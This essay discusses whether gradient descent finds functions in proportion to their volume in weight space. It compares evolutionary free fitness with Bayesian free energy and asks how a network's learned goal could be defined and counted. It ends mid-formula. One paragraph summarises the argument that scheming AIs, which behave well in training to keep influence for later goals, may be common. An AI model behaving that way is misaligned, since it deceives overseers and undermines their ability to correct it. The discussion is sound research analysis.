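Random weights favour simple functions. This bias explains what trained networks learn only if gradient descent tends to reach the same functions as drawing weights at random until they fit the data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods function by function and concluded that this is roughly true.

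"Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" compares two probabilities. P_SGD(f|S) is the chance that SGD, starting from random weights and training on the examples S, ends at the function f. P_B(f|S) is the chance that randomly drawn weights compute f, given that they fit every example in S. P_B is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from the prior over functions. If the two probabilities are equal, SGD in effect samples functions from that posterior.

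### Estimating both probabilities

The main experiment trained a network with two layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to sort 10,000 MNIST digits into odd and even. Two trained networks would almost never agree on every possible input, so Mingard and colleagues counted their functions as the same if they gave identical labels to 100 other digits. This still leaves 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible functions.

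P_SGD was estimated by training a million networks from different random weights, stopping each one once it made no errors on the training digits, and counting how often each set of 100 labels appeared.

Mingard and colleagues estimated P_B with a Gaussian process instead of sampling networks, because random weights almost never fit the 10,000 training digits. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of images follow a joint normal distribution, and the architecture determines how strongly the outputs for any two images are correlated. Once the outputs for the training digits are fixed, a standard formula gives the distribution of the outputs for the other 100. They drew a million samples from this distribution and used the sign of each output as its label.

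This method assumes that layers of 1,024 neurons behave like infinitely wide ones. It is also slightly stricter than requiring the network to fit the labels, because its formula needs numerical targets and so favours outputs close to −1 or 1. A network fits the labels as long as each output has the right sign. For the loss that engineers normally use in classification, the researchers needed a further approximation. The two probabilities agreed less closely with that loss, possibly because of the extra approximation.

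### How good was the match?

The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the probability for SGD and 99.96% for random weights. In each case, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability, and the two estimates for a given function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations between the two estimates for image-recognition networks on pictures of clothing, and a reasonable correlation for a text network on film reviews.

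Gradient descent and random sampling can match more easily than the number of possible functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different digits were roughly independent, so multiplying the error rates of individual digits gives a good estimate of how likely a combination of errors is. Much of the agreement may therefore come from both methods tending to misclassify the same digits.

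The two methods also matched poorly when 20% of the training digits had random labels. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the probability under random sampling, but only 24.3% under the optimiser. The optimiser's average error was 13.4%, more than twice the Gaussian process's 5.8%. Random labels weaken the bias among the functions that fit the training data, so no small group of functions dominates, and a function's volume poorly predicts whether training will find it.

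### Guessing until the weights fit

Chiang, Ni and colleagues avoided the Gaussian process in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). Their "guess-and-check" method draws random weights until a network labels every training example correctly. With very few training examples, networks found this way did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD. An earlier study, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, also suggested that good generalisation does not depend on one particular training method, since networks trained with 11 gradient methods and two other methods all generalised far better than a linear model.

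Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that do not. If this is true, almost any method that finds a fit will probably find one that generalises well.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. They used each method to find 2,000 networks that fit 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew SGD's starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD scored 83.6% on new images and guess-and-check scored 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD scored 96.3%.

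Guess-and-check does not depend on the scale of the weights, because rescaling a ReLU layer leaves the labels the same. The scale affects SGD through the loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z measures how strongly the network favours the correct label. At z = 1 the loss is 0.31, but at z = 20 it is about two billionths. A network with large weights has large outputs, so its loss is almost zero as soon as its labels are right. The gradient is then almost zero too, so SGD stops, even if some examples are very close to the boundary between the classes.

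Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted all the examples, but SGD still improved their accuracy on new images in almost every case. The functions that SGD finds must therefore take up a small part of the fitting volume. This is good evidence against the strong form of the volume hypothesis, although only for very small data sets. Labelling by coin flip would get 16 images right about once in 65,000 attempts and 32 images about once in four billion, so guess-and-check soon becomes impossible with more images.

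Network size also affected the two methods differently. Making layers wider improved SGD but hardly changed guess-and-check, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and did not help SGD. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proved a different pattern for matrix factorisation, a simpler problem in which the model is a product of matrices. There, guess-and-check gets worse with width and better with depth. The effects of width and depth therefore seem to depend on the problem.

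### Counting weights by accuracy

In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) studied a small network that learned to classify points on spirals. Zhang used a method from physics for measuring volumes too small to find by random sampling, and defined entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weights with a given accuracy or loss. Among weights that fitted the training data, those in the largest volumes also classified new points very well.

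Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this to four tasks in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*. They found that typical weights, meaning those in the largest volumes, generally did better than the weights SGD reached. The advantage was larger in narrower networks.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggested in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that Peleg and Hein had found the opposite because the answer depends on the amount of data. For networks that sort images into ten classes, they counted how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Each weight could only be −1 or 1, so a network with 75,958 weights has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings.

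They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through the settings:

1. It starts by assuming that every combination of accuracies is equally common.
2. It flips a few weights and measures the new accuracies. If its current estimate says the new combination is rarer than the old one, it accepts the change. If the new combination is k times as common, it accepts with probability 1/k.
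3. It then raises its estimate for the combination where it ends up, which makes it less likely to return there.
4. Once it has visited all the combinations about equally often, it repeats the process with smaller adjustments.

Suppose 1,000 times as many weight settings give a test accuracy of 75% as give 80%. An unrestricted walk would spend nearly all its time at 75%. To visit both equally often, the algorithm must accept moves from 80% to 75% only one time in 1,000. The estimates that balance the visits therefore also give the relative numbers of settings. The longest run took 645 hours.

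Among weight settings that fit all the training images, the number at each test accuracy fell steeply on both sides of a peak, so random sampling would almost always give a test accuracy near that peak. For the basic network on MNIST, Pakman and colleagues compared the peak with the test accuracies from SGD and from full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step.

| Training images | Typical fitting weights | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
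| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Guessing labels would give 10% accuracy. Typical weights achieved 38% of full-batch gradient descent's improvement over chance with 30 images and 83% with 600. Even with 600 images, they made more than twice as many errors as gradient descent.

Pakman and colleagues tested three networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Gradient descent beat typical weights at every training set size. Its lead shrank in all six cases between 30 and 300 images, but less consistently after that. For the deeper network on MNIST, the lead of full-batch gradient descent grew from 8.3 to 12.6 percentage points between 300 and 600 images. SGD's lead grew in three of the six cases.

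More data seems to help typical weights relative to gradient descent, but this does not fully reconcile the earlier results. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images, while Pakman and colleagues describe Yang and colleagues' experiments as using many training examples. But gradient descent still did better with 600 images, so the new counts do not show at what point, if any, typical weights would do better. Network width may also matter, since in one of Yang and colleagues' examples the advantage of typical weights disappeared once the network was wide enough.

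Binary weights are another possible cause. They make the possible weight settings countable, but ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust them, so Pakman and colleagues used a version that adjusts continuous weights and rounds them to −1 or 1. Even a single neuron with binary weights has solutions that are far from typical. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes rare, dense clusters of fitting weights that training algorithms can reach and that generalise better than the much more numerous typical solutions. Similar clusters exist in small networks with continuous weights, so binary weights probably do not create the effect, though they could change its size.

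Volume may be more useful for ruling out bad solutions than for identifying the best ones. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), "poisoned" solutions, which fit the training data but generalise poorly, had much smaller volumes than ordinary ones. Their small volumes would explain why training almost never finds them.

### What gradient descent adds

Gradient descent has biases of its own, and some are also toward simplicity. Lai and Jin (2025) review several examples in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*. Kalimeris and colleagues found that a linear classifier could account for most of what a network learned early in training, before it learned anything more complex. Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones.

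Shah and colleagues gave networks two features that each predicted the label. One separated the classes with a single threshold, and the other needed several. The networks relied on the simpler feature even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin.

Finding that a trained network computes a simple function is weak evidence for the volume hypothesis. Training may find the function because it occupies a large volume of parameter space, or because training reaches simple functions first and stops before reaching more complex ones. Comparing trained networks with randomly sampled networks that fit the same data separates these explanations better.

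Training also changes the features a network uses. The Gaussian process leaves this out because it describes an infinitely wide network whose measure of how similar two images are stays fixed. An ordinary network can adjust its inner layers until images that need the same label produce similar activity. The close match on odd and even digits suggests that these changes made little difference there, but they may matter more on tasks where the original measure of similarity predicts the labels poorly.

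Step size also affects which solutions gradient descent finds. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, the loss is approximately ½hw², where w is the distance from the bottom and h is the curvature. The slope is hw, so a step of size η changes w to (1 − ηh)w. The distance shrinks only if h is less than 2/η. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle only in valleys with a curvature below 20, and doubling the step size lowers this limit to 10. Larger steps therefore push training out of narrow valleys, even when it gets close to the bottom. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* also reports that instabilities in gradient descent favour flatter solutions. Pakman and colleagues cite evidence that large steps also lead networks to learn features with fewer independent components.

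Mingard and colleagues saw effects of this kind in their own experiments. With one common variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 digits increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Making the steps four times as large brought it down to 2.14%. They regard such differences as secondary, but these effects could determine which of several good functions a network learns.

Most of gradient descent's advantage over random sampling seems to come from following the gradient rather than from choosing batches at random. Lai and Jin report that Geiping and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 with full batches and explicit penalties, and reached 95.67% accuracy, comparable to well-tuned SGD. Full-batch gradient descent also did better than SGD in most of Pakman and colleagues' comparisons.

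### Large regions that training does not reach

Mingard and colleagues compare their result with the arrival of the frequent, in which evolution reaches frequent phenotypes because mutation produces them more often. They stopped training as soon as the network fit the training data, so their result depended on which function SGD reached first. But SGD follows the slope of the loss, so a function's volume in parameter space matters only if larger regions also attract more starting points.

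Mingard and colleagues expect gradient descent to favor the same functions as random sampling when the volumes of weight space that produce each function differ by many orders of magnitude, because other influences on the training path are then too small to reverse the ranking by volume. When the volumes are closer in size, the path can matter more. Their results with random labels fit this explanation.

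Both SGD and an evolving population search locally, so either may fail to reach a large region far from its starting point. A population can miss a fairly frequent RNA structure if no genotype near its own produces it. A series of improvements can also lead to a rare result, such as the beetle-shaped biomorph. SGD behaved similarly when it improved guessed networks, because it kept following the loss after it had fitted every example.

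The starting point would matter less if training continued for long enough. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that if SGD's noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, SGD would follow a Langevin process, a kind of random motion that physicists use to model particles in a fluid. It would eventually visit regions of weight space in proportion to their volume, but more often where the loss is low. In real networks, the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and Mingard and colleagues warn that reaching these proportions could take too long to be practical.

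*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* uses a similar idea from physics to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and starts to generalise only much later. It compares ordinary training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, because the weights get stuck in a solution that fits the examples but does not generalise.

A network can score well on test data without having reached a typical solution. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks learned modular arithmetic and then had to memorise new, noisy data. Networks sampled from the largest volumes and networks trained with AdamW, a widely used relative of SGD, both generalised well at first. After memorising the noisy data, the sampled networks kept an accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

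## Do free fitness in evolution and free energy in learning describe the same trade-off?

Given enough time, an evolving population tends to have phenotypes that combine high fitness with many genotypes. Free fitness measures this balance. Free energy measures a similar balance in Bayesian learning, between low loss and a large volume of weights. The two formulas have nearly the same form. Both describe a search that has run long enough that its starting point no longer matters, but real populations and training runs may stop well before that.

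### Fitness and the number of genotypes

Iwasa (1988), in *Free fitness that always increases in evolution*, defined free fitness as an average measure of fitness plus an entropy term, which is larger when the population could be in many different states. Free fitness rises over time and is highest at equilibrium. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, derived this equilibrium for finite populations, and Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, extended the result to a wider range of models.

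The derivation assumes that mutations are rare enough for the whole population to have one genotype at a time. Suppose that genotypes x and y are one mutation apart, that mutation is equally likely in both directions, and that y is r times as fit as x. In the Moran model, where one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, a single y mutant takes over a population of N with probability

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ).

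Replacing r with 1/r gives the probability that a single x mutant takes over a population of y. The first probability divided by the second is r^(N−1). If N is 1,000 and y is 1% fitter, this is 1.01⁹⁹⁹, so a change from x to y is about 21,000 times as likely as a change back.

At the steady state, changes from x to y are as common as changes from y to x. The population is therefore about 21,000 times as likely to have genotype y as genotype x. More generally, the long-run probability of a genotype with fitness W is proportional to Wᵛ, where v is of the order of the population size N. The exponent is N − 1 in this model and about 2N in the Wright–Fisher model. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* gives N − 2 for a version of the Moran model in which death comes before birth.

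Sella and Hirsh point out that harmful mutations take over as often as helpful ones at the steady state, because every change is as common as its reverse. This contradicts a basic assumption of the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution.

Khatri and Goldstein (2015), in *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution and the population size dependence*, move from genotypes to phenotypes by adding up the probabilities within each neutral set. All Ω genotypes in the set have the same fitness, so the phenotype's probability is proportional to Ω × Wᵛ. The logarithm of this is its free fitness:

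free fitness = v ln W + ln Ω.

Khatri and Goldstein divide both terms by v, which does not change how phenotypes rank.

Suppose one phenotype is 1% fitter than another but has only a millionth as many genotypes. The fitter phenotype becomes the more likely of the two once 1.01ᵛ exceeds a million, at a v of about 1,400. The other phenotype is about 900 times as likely as the fitter one at v = 700, but the fitter one is about 1,200 times as likely at v = 2,100. The threshold rises only with the logarithm of the ratio of genotype counts, so even if the less fit phenotype had 10⁵⁰ times as many genotypes, the fitter one would be more likely once v exceeded about 11,600.

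Small populations therefore tend to settle further from the best phenotype. Khatri and Goldstein illustrate this with a protein that controls a gene by binding to DNA. They represent the protein and its binding site as strings of 0s and 1s, and each mismatch between them weakens the binding. With ten positions, there is one way to have no mismatches, 45 ways to have two and 252 ways to have five. Selection favours few mismatches, but more genotypes have five mismatches than any other number. In a small population, this difference in numbers has more influence relative to selection, so binding is weaker and closer to failing.

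If two such populations are isolated, a hybrid may inherit the protein from one and the binding site from the other. The model predicts that these hybrids fail sooner when the populations are small, so small populations should form new species faster. Khatri and Goldstein cite cichlid fish in Lake Malawi, which live in small populations and stopped interbreeding within one to ten million years. Chickens, which have a much larger effective population, can still hybridise with guineafowl after about 55 million years of separation. This is weak support, since fish and birds differ in many other ways.

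Even large populations usually settle slightly below a fitness peak. Kinney (2026), in *Mount Fuji's stubby peak*, studied landscapes in which each site contributes separately to fitness. In these landscapes, the number of genotypes rises very steeply just below the maximum, so a small loss of fitness makes many more genotypes available.

Mutation must be rarer than about 1/(L × N × ln N) per base per generation, a limit cited by Manhart and colleagues, where L is the length of the sequence and N is the population size. For a population of 1,000 and a gene of 1,000 bases, the limit is roughly 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. Khatri (2018), in *Survival of the frequent at finite population size and mutation rate*, derived the long-run distribution for higher mutation rates and found that phenotypes with more genotypes still have an advantage.

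### Loss and the volume of weights

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the network's weights by the probability that the setting gives to the data. If the loss L is the average negative log probability per example, the probability of the data is e^(−nL) for n examples. The total of these products over a region of weights measures how strongly the prior and the data together support that region. The region's free energy is the negative logarithm of this total, so lower free energy means stronger support.

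Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory approximates the total for large n. In a region around one solution with loss L, weights whose loss is 1/n higher than L have their factor divided by e (about 2.7), and weights with much higher loss contribute almost nothing. The region's total is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of weights whose loss is within 1/n of L.

As the permitted extra loss ε gets smaller, this volume shrinks roughly as εᶜ. The exponent c, usually written λ, is the local learning coefficient. Setting ε = 1/n gives a volume of about n⁻ᶜ, and taking the negative logarithm of the total gives

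free energy ≈ nL + c ln n.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) also gives a smaller correction that depends on ln ln n.

If the loss rises as w² for a single weight w, it stays below ε while w is between −√ε and √ε. The width of this range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so c = 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, the range shrinks only as ε^(1/4), so c = 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to c. When d weights each raise the loss as w², c is d/2 and the complexity penalty is (d/2) ln n, as in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing statistical models. Neural networks usually have a c below d/2, because many combinations of changes to their weights hardly affect the loss.

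*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that exact values of c are known for networks without nonlinear steps, and derives an upper limit for three-layer networks. For larger networks, researchers estimate c with a method from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023). They add a controlled amount of noise to the weights while keeping them near the trained solution, and measure how much the loss rises on average. For a given amount of noise, a larger rise means a larger c.

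Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a learning coefficient 10 higher. With n examples, the lower loss reduces its free energy by 0.01n, while the higher learning coefficient adds 10 ln n. These effects cancel when n / ln n = 1,000, or at about 9,100 examples. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. The odds favour the simple solution by about 3 to 1 at 9,000 examples and the complex one by about 2,700 to 1 at 10,000. The terms that this approximation leaves out, including the effect of the prior, could move the switching point.

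### How closely do the formulas match?

The match is exact for individual genotypes and weight settings. At the evolutionary steady state, a genotype's probability is its probability without selection multiplied by e^(v ln W). In Bayesian learning, the probability of a weight setting is its prior probability multiplied by e^(−nL), apart from a constant that makes the total 1.

| Evolution | Bayesian learning |
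| --- | --- |
| genotype | setting of the weights |
| steady state without selection | prior over weights |
| log fitness, ln W | negative loss, −L |
| v, about the population size | n, the number of examples |
| log of the number of genotypes, ln Ω | log of the volume of near-optimal weights, about −c ln n |
| highest free fitness | lowest free energy |

The formulas differ once one adds up the genotypes or weights. A neutral set has a fixed size, so the penalty for the million-to-one disadvantage in the earlier example is always ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as n grows, because weights with slightly different losses are easier to tell apart with more data. The penalty for complexity in learning therefore keeps rising, although more slowly than the benefit of a lower loss.

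This also means that c is not the counterpart of phenotype frequency, because c measures how fast a volume shrinks and frequency measures a volume. Evolution and learning are more alike if the loss counts only wrong labels, as in the guess-and-check experiments. All the weights that compute a given function then have the same loss and fill a fixed volume. For these functions, c is zero, and the difference in their free energies comes from the logs of their volumes, which the approximation leaves out.

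Free energy can predict a sequence of increasingly complex solutions because the number of examples usually grows during learning. Free fitness predicts a similar sequence only if the population keeps growing, which it need not do as it evolves.

Physicists use the same equation for particles, with inverse temperature in place of v or n. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* questions whether population size can generally serve as the equivalent of inverse temperature, because the substitution is justified only while the environment stays the same.

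### What the steady state leaves out

Free fitness can be misleading over shorter times, as the earlier example of phenotypes A and B shows. Mutation produced A a thousand times as often as B, but B was about 9% fitter than A. If A also has a thousand times as many genotypes as B, free fitness favours B once v exceeds about 81. In a Wright–Fisher population of 1,000, it favours B by about 10⁷¹ to 1, yet A is about 100 times as likely as B to take over first.

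Both results are correct, but they apply at different times. If mutation cannot turn A directly into B, the population must return to the original phenotype before it can reach B. With one new mutant every ten generations, that return would take about 200 billion generations, even if every mutation of A restored the original phenotype. A would then probably take over again.

*The Arrival of the Frequent* calls its effect "fundamentally different" from free fitness because the effect occurs before the population has found the fitter phenotype. Free fitness is useful when mutation is frequent enough for the population to find both phenotypes regularly, and it helps explain the survival of the flattest.

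Neural network training may also stop far from a steady state. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, show that gradient descent can depart from the Bayesian distribution even within one valley of the loss. If a valley curves four times as sharply in one direction as in another, the Bayesian distribution is twice as wide in the flatter direction. But after time t, gradient descent without noise multiplies the distance from the bottom by e⁻ᵗ in the flatter direction and by e⁻⁴ᵗ in the steeper one. By t = 3, points that started equally spread in both directions are about 8,100 times as spread out in the flatter one.

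SGD's noise does not fully correct this, because the noise is uneven across directions. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that volume may still determine which valley training reaches, if not where in the valley the weights end up. That would be enough for large volumes to favour simple functions, but only if the probability of training reaching a valley is roughly proportional to the valley's volume.

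### From simple to complex policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what its actions achieve. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the policy's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended Watanabe's formula to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replacing loss with regret and using the number of episodes as n.

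In ordinary Bayesian learning, e^(−nL) is the probability that the weights give to the data. A reward is not a probability, so the extension requires an additional assumption, which Elliott and colleagues borrow from control theory, that e^(−cost) can be treated as one. Their proof also requires that the best policies almost always earn the best possible reward, which is true if the environment contains no randomness.

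The formula then predicts that a simple policy with high regret can be favoured at first and that a more complex policy with lower regret replaces it later. The switch comes when

n / ln n = difference in c / difference in regret.

Elliott and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ordinary training. A simulated mouse on an 11 × 11 grid received a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. Each extra step reduced the reward, by 2% in the main experiment. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of the episodes and in a random cell in the others. They trained 25 networks this way, and the networks typically went through three stages.

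| Stage | Policy | Average estimate of c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 29.5 |
| 2 | go to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on a shortest path | 125.5 |
| 3 | take a shortest path to the cheese | 328.3 |

As the theory predicts, regret stayed nearly constant within each stage and fell quickly between stages, while the estimate of c rose. The estimates varied considerably between networks in the later stages, with standard deviations of 46 and 85, but the averages were far apart.

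Some networks skipped the second stage, and none went through it when each extra step reduced the reward by only 1% and at least 60% of the episodes had randomly placed cheese. This is consistent with the formula, because an intermediate policy may never have the lowest free energy. The estimate of c also fell gradually within the second and third stages. In a follow-up on the same task, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found that the network's internal representation kept getting simpler after its policy had almost stopped changing.

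The experiment supports the predicted order of stages, but it is weaker evidence that free energy causes that order. Gradient descent often learns simple patterns before complex ones, which could produce the same order even if training doesn't approach the Bayesian distribution. The predictions tested were also qualitative, namely that regret would fall in sudden drops and that c would rise at the same time. Elliott and colleagues say that the exact relationship between the Bayesian distribution and SGD is still an open problem.

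### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate a volume directly instead of measuring how fast it shrinks. They look for all the nearby weights that give almost the same outputs as the trained network:

1. They choose a random direction from the trained weights.
2. They move in that direction until the network's outputs differ from the original ones by more than a set amount, and record the distance.
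3. They repeat this for many directions and combine the distances into a volume. Weights that are more likely at the start of training count for more.

The result is an estimate of the probability that randomly drawn weights would land in this region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, it is about one in 10^360,000,000. The probability is so small partly because the model has about 31 million weights. The exponent works out to roughly 12 decimal digits per weight.

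These estimates are difficult because a few unusually long directions can contain nearly all of the volume. With d weights, doubling the distance in one direction multiplies its contribution by up to 2ᵈ, which is about 10^300,000 for a million weights. Random directions usually miss the longest ones, so the estimate is almost always too low. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by choosing flatter directions more often and correcting for this choice. They use information that the optimiser Adam already collects during training. It is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

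The volume around Pythia 31M shrank throughout training, as expected if the model was learning more complex functions. Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image-recognition network with a "poisoned" one, which they trained to do badly on held-out images. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume, probably because the conflicting goal slowed its learning. After about 30,000 steps, its volume became the smaller of the two, around the time its performance on other images got much worse. This suggests that volume can reveal poor generalisation, but it does not show that volume determines what a network learns.

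The results also differ from estimates of the local learning coefficient. As Scherlis and Belrose allowed smaller differences in outputs, the volume shrank about as fast as it would if every weight mattered independently. Studies of the local learning coefficient find slower shrinkage, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Scherlis and Belrose suggest two possible reasons for the difference. They compare outputs instead of losses, and they count weight settings less if those settings are unlikely at the start of training. The two methods may therefore disagree about which of two networks is simpler.

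Neither method measures how likely training is to reach a given network. That would require knowing the volume of starting weights from which training leads to that network, which could be large even if the final region is small. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating this volume as a more direct test of whether training favours large regions.

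## What would count as the phenotype when a network learns a goal?

Researchers can count how often random weights produce a Boolean function because they can check whether two networks compute the same one. Goals are harder to count because two networks may both reach the cheese in every training maze but head for different places in a new one, and it is not obvious whether they had the same goal. Until someone decides what makes two goals the same, neither a goal's frequency nor its complexity has a definite value. Unlike RNA folds, goals have no standard levels of detail at which to repeat the analysis.

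### Four candidate definitions

The coarsest definition of a network's goal is what the network does on the training inputs. All networks that fit the training data perfectly then have the same goal, so it makes no sense to ask which goal training finds. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might go to the doors or to the red objects, but its goal would be the same in either case under this definition.

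Defining the goal by behaviour on all inputs separates them, but it also separates agents that want the same thing and have different beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that has correctly learned that the usual treatment works for 60% of patients and an alternative for 40%. Two internal models of how the treatments interact with blood pressure fit its training data equally well. Suppose a separate drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at the same value. Under the first model, the usual treatment then works for 80% of these patients and the alternative for 20%, while under the second the figures are 40% and 80%. An AI with the first model would keep the usual treatment and an AI with the second would switch, although both are trying to help as many patients as possible.

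A third option is to look inside the network for a representation that steers its choices. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this for a network trained with cheese always near the top-right corner. They found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer, that tracked the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with only 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. This is good evidence that the channels affect where the network goes. However, the network sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese, and the distance to the cheese helped predict which it would do. By this definition, one network can have several goals, each active in different circumstances.

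Finally, one can define the goal as the reward function that best explains the network's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective and distinguish it from the mesa-objective, which is the objective a network uses if it searches internally among possible actions. A behavioural objective need not correspond to anything inside the system, since even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Under this definition, two networks have the same goal if the same reward function best explains their behaviour, even if they work differently inside or one is more skilled than the other.

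### Counting goals in a corridor

A corridor of three cells is enough to compare the definitions. The agent starts in the middle. One end has a door, and one end, possibly the same one, has red walls. In training, the door is always at the red end, which can be either the left or the right, and the agent has to go there. After training, the door and the red walls may be at opposite ends. There are four possible situations, two of which occur in training.

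A policy chooses left or right in each of the four situations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 policies. Four of them fit the training data. When the cues conflict, one goes to the door, one goes to the red end, one always goes right and one always goes left.

The frequency of each policy depends on the map from weights to policies. Suppose that the agent is a single neuron that computes

score = d × D + r × C + s

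and moves right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. D is 1 if the door is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and C does the same for the red walls. The weights d and r can each be 0, 1 or 2. The weight s, a preference for one side, can be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. Of the 36 possible settings, 28 fit the training data, namely those in which d + r is larger than the size of s. When the cues conflict, the agent follows the door if d − r is larger than the size of s, and the red walls if r − d is. Otherwise it goes to its preferred side.

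| Definition of the goal | Number of settings with each goal | Most frequent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| behaviour in training | go to the red door: 28 | red door, 100% |
| behaviour in all four situations | door: 8; red: 8; right if the cues conflict: 6; left if they conflict: 6 | door and red, 29% each |
| cues with a nonzero weight | door only: 6; red only: 6; both: 16 | both cues, 57% |
| reward that best explains behaviour | door: 8; red: 8; either one equally: 12 | either one, 43% |

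The last row allows only three candidate rewards, which value reaching the door, reaching the red end, or both equally. An agent that always goes right when the cues conflict reaches the door in one such situation and the red end in the other, so the equal reward explains it best. If the list also included rewards with a small bonus for the right or left end, the 12 settings would split into two groups of six, and the door and red rewards would again be the most frequent. If a reward only had to be consistent with behaviour, the equal reward would fit all 28 settings, because under it either end is optimal when the cues conflict.

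The internal definition also groups settings differently from the behavioural ones. With s = 0.5 and d = 2, agents with r = 0 and r = 1 behave the same in all four situations, but only the agent with r = 1 uses the red walls. If the door were removed, the agent with r = 0 would always go right, while the other would go to the red end. A phenotype defined by behaviour on "all inputs" therefore depends on which inputs one thinks to include.

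Arguments about advanced AI can also depend on what counts as the phenotype. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an argument that scheming is likely because so many long-term goals lead to it. A schemer is an AI that seeks influence after training as a means to some further goal, and so behaves during training in ways that preserve that influence. Schemers may form one very large phenotype if we group AIs by strategy, but if we group them by goal, each kind of schemer is a separate phenotype and may be rare.

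### Why behaviour does not reveal the reward

The corridor example assumed that the agent pursues its reward competently. Without that assumption, the best reward is not defined. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a planner. An observer sees only the policy π, and so knows only that the planner p and the reward R satisfy p(R) = π. Any reward can satisfy this equation if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces π.

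For the agent that always goes to the door, at least four pairs work:

| Planner | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| chooses the best action | 1 for reaching the door |
| chooses the worst action | −1 for reaching the door |
| goes to the door whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever action the agent actually takes |

Watching the agent in more situations cannot distinguish these pairs, because they predict the same action in every situation. More observation can help with the better-known ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. If the agent is known to act optimally, observing it in enough environments can determine its reward, except for changes of scale that don't affect its preferences.

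Most of these pairs look contrived, so one might expect a preference for short descriptions to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy from them, so the pair cannot have a much shorter description than the policy itself:

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c,

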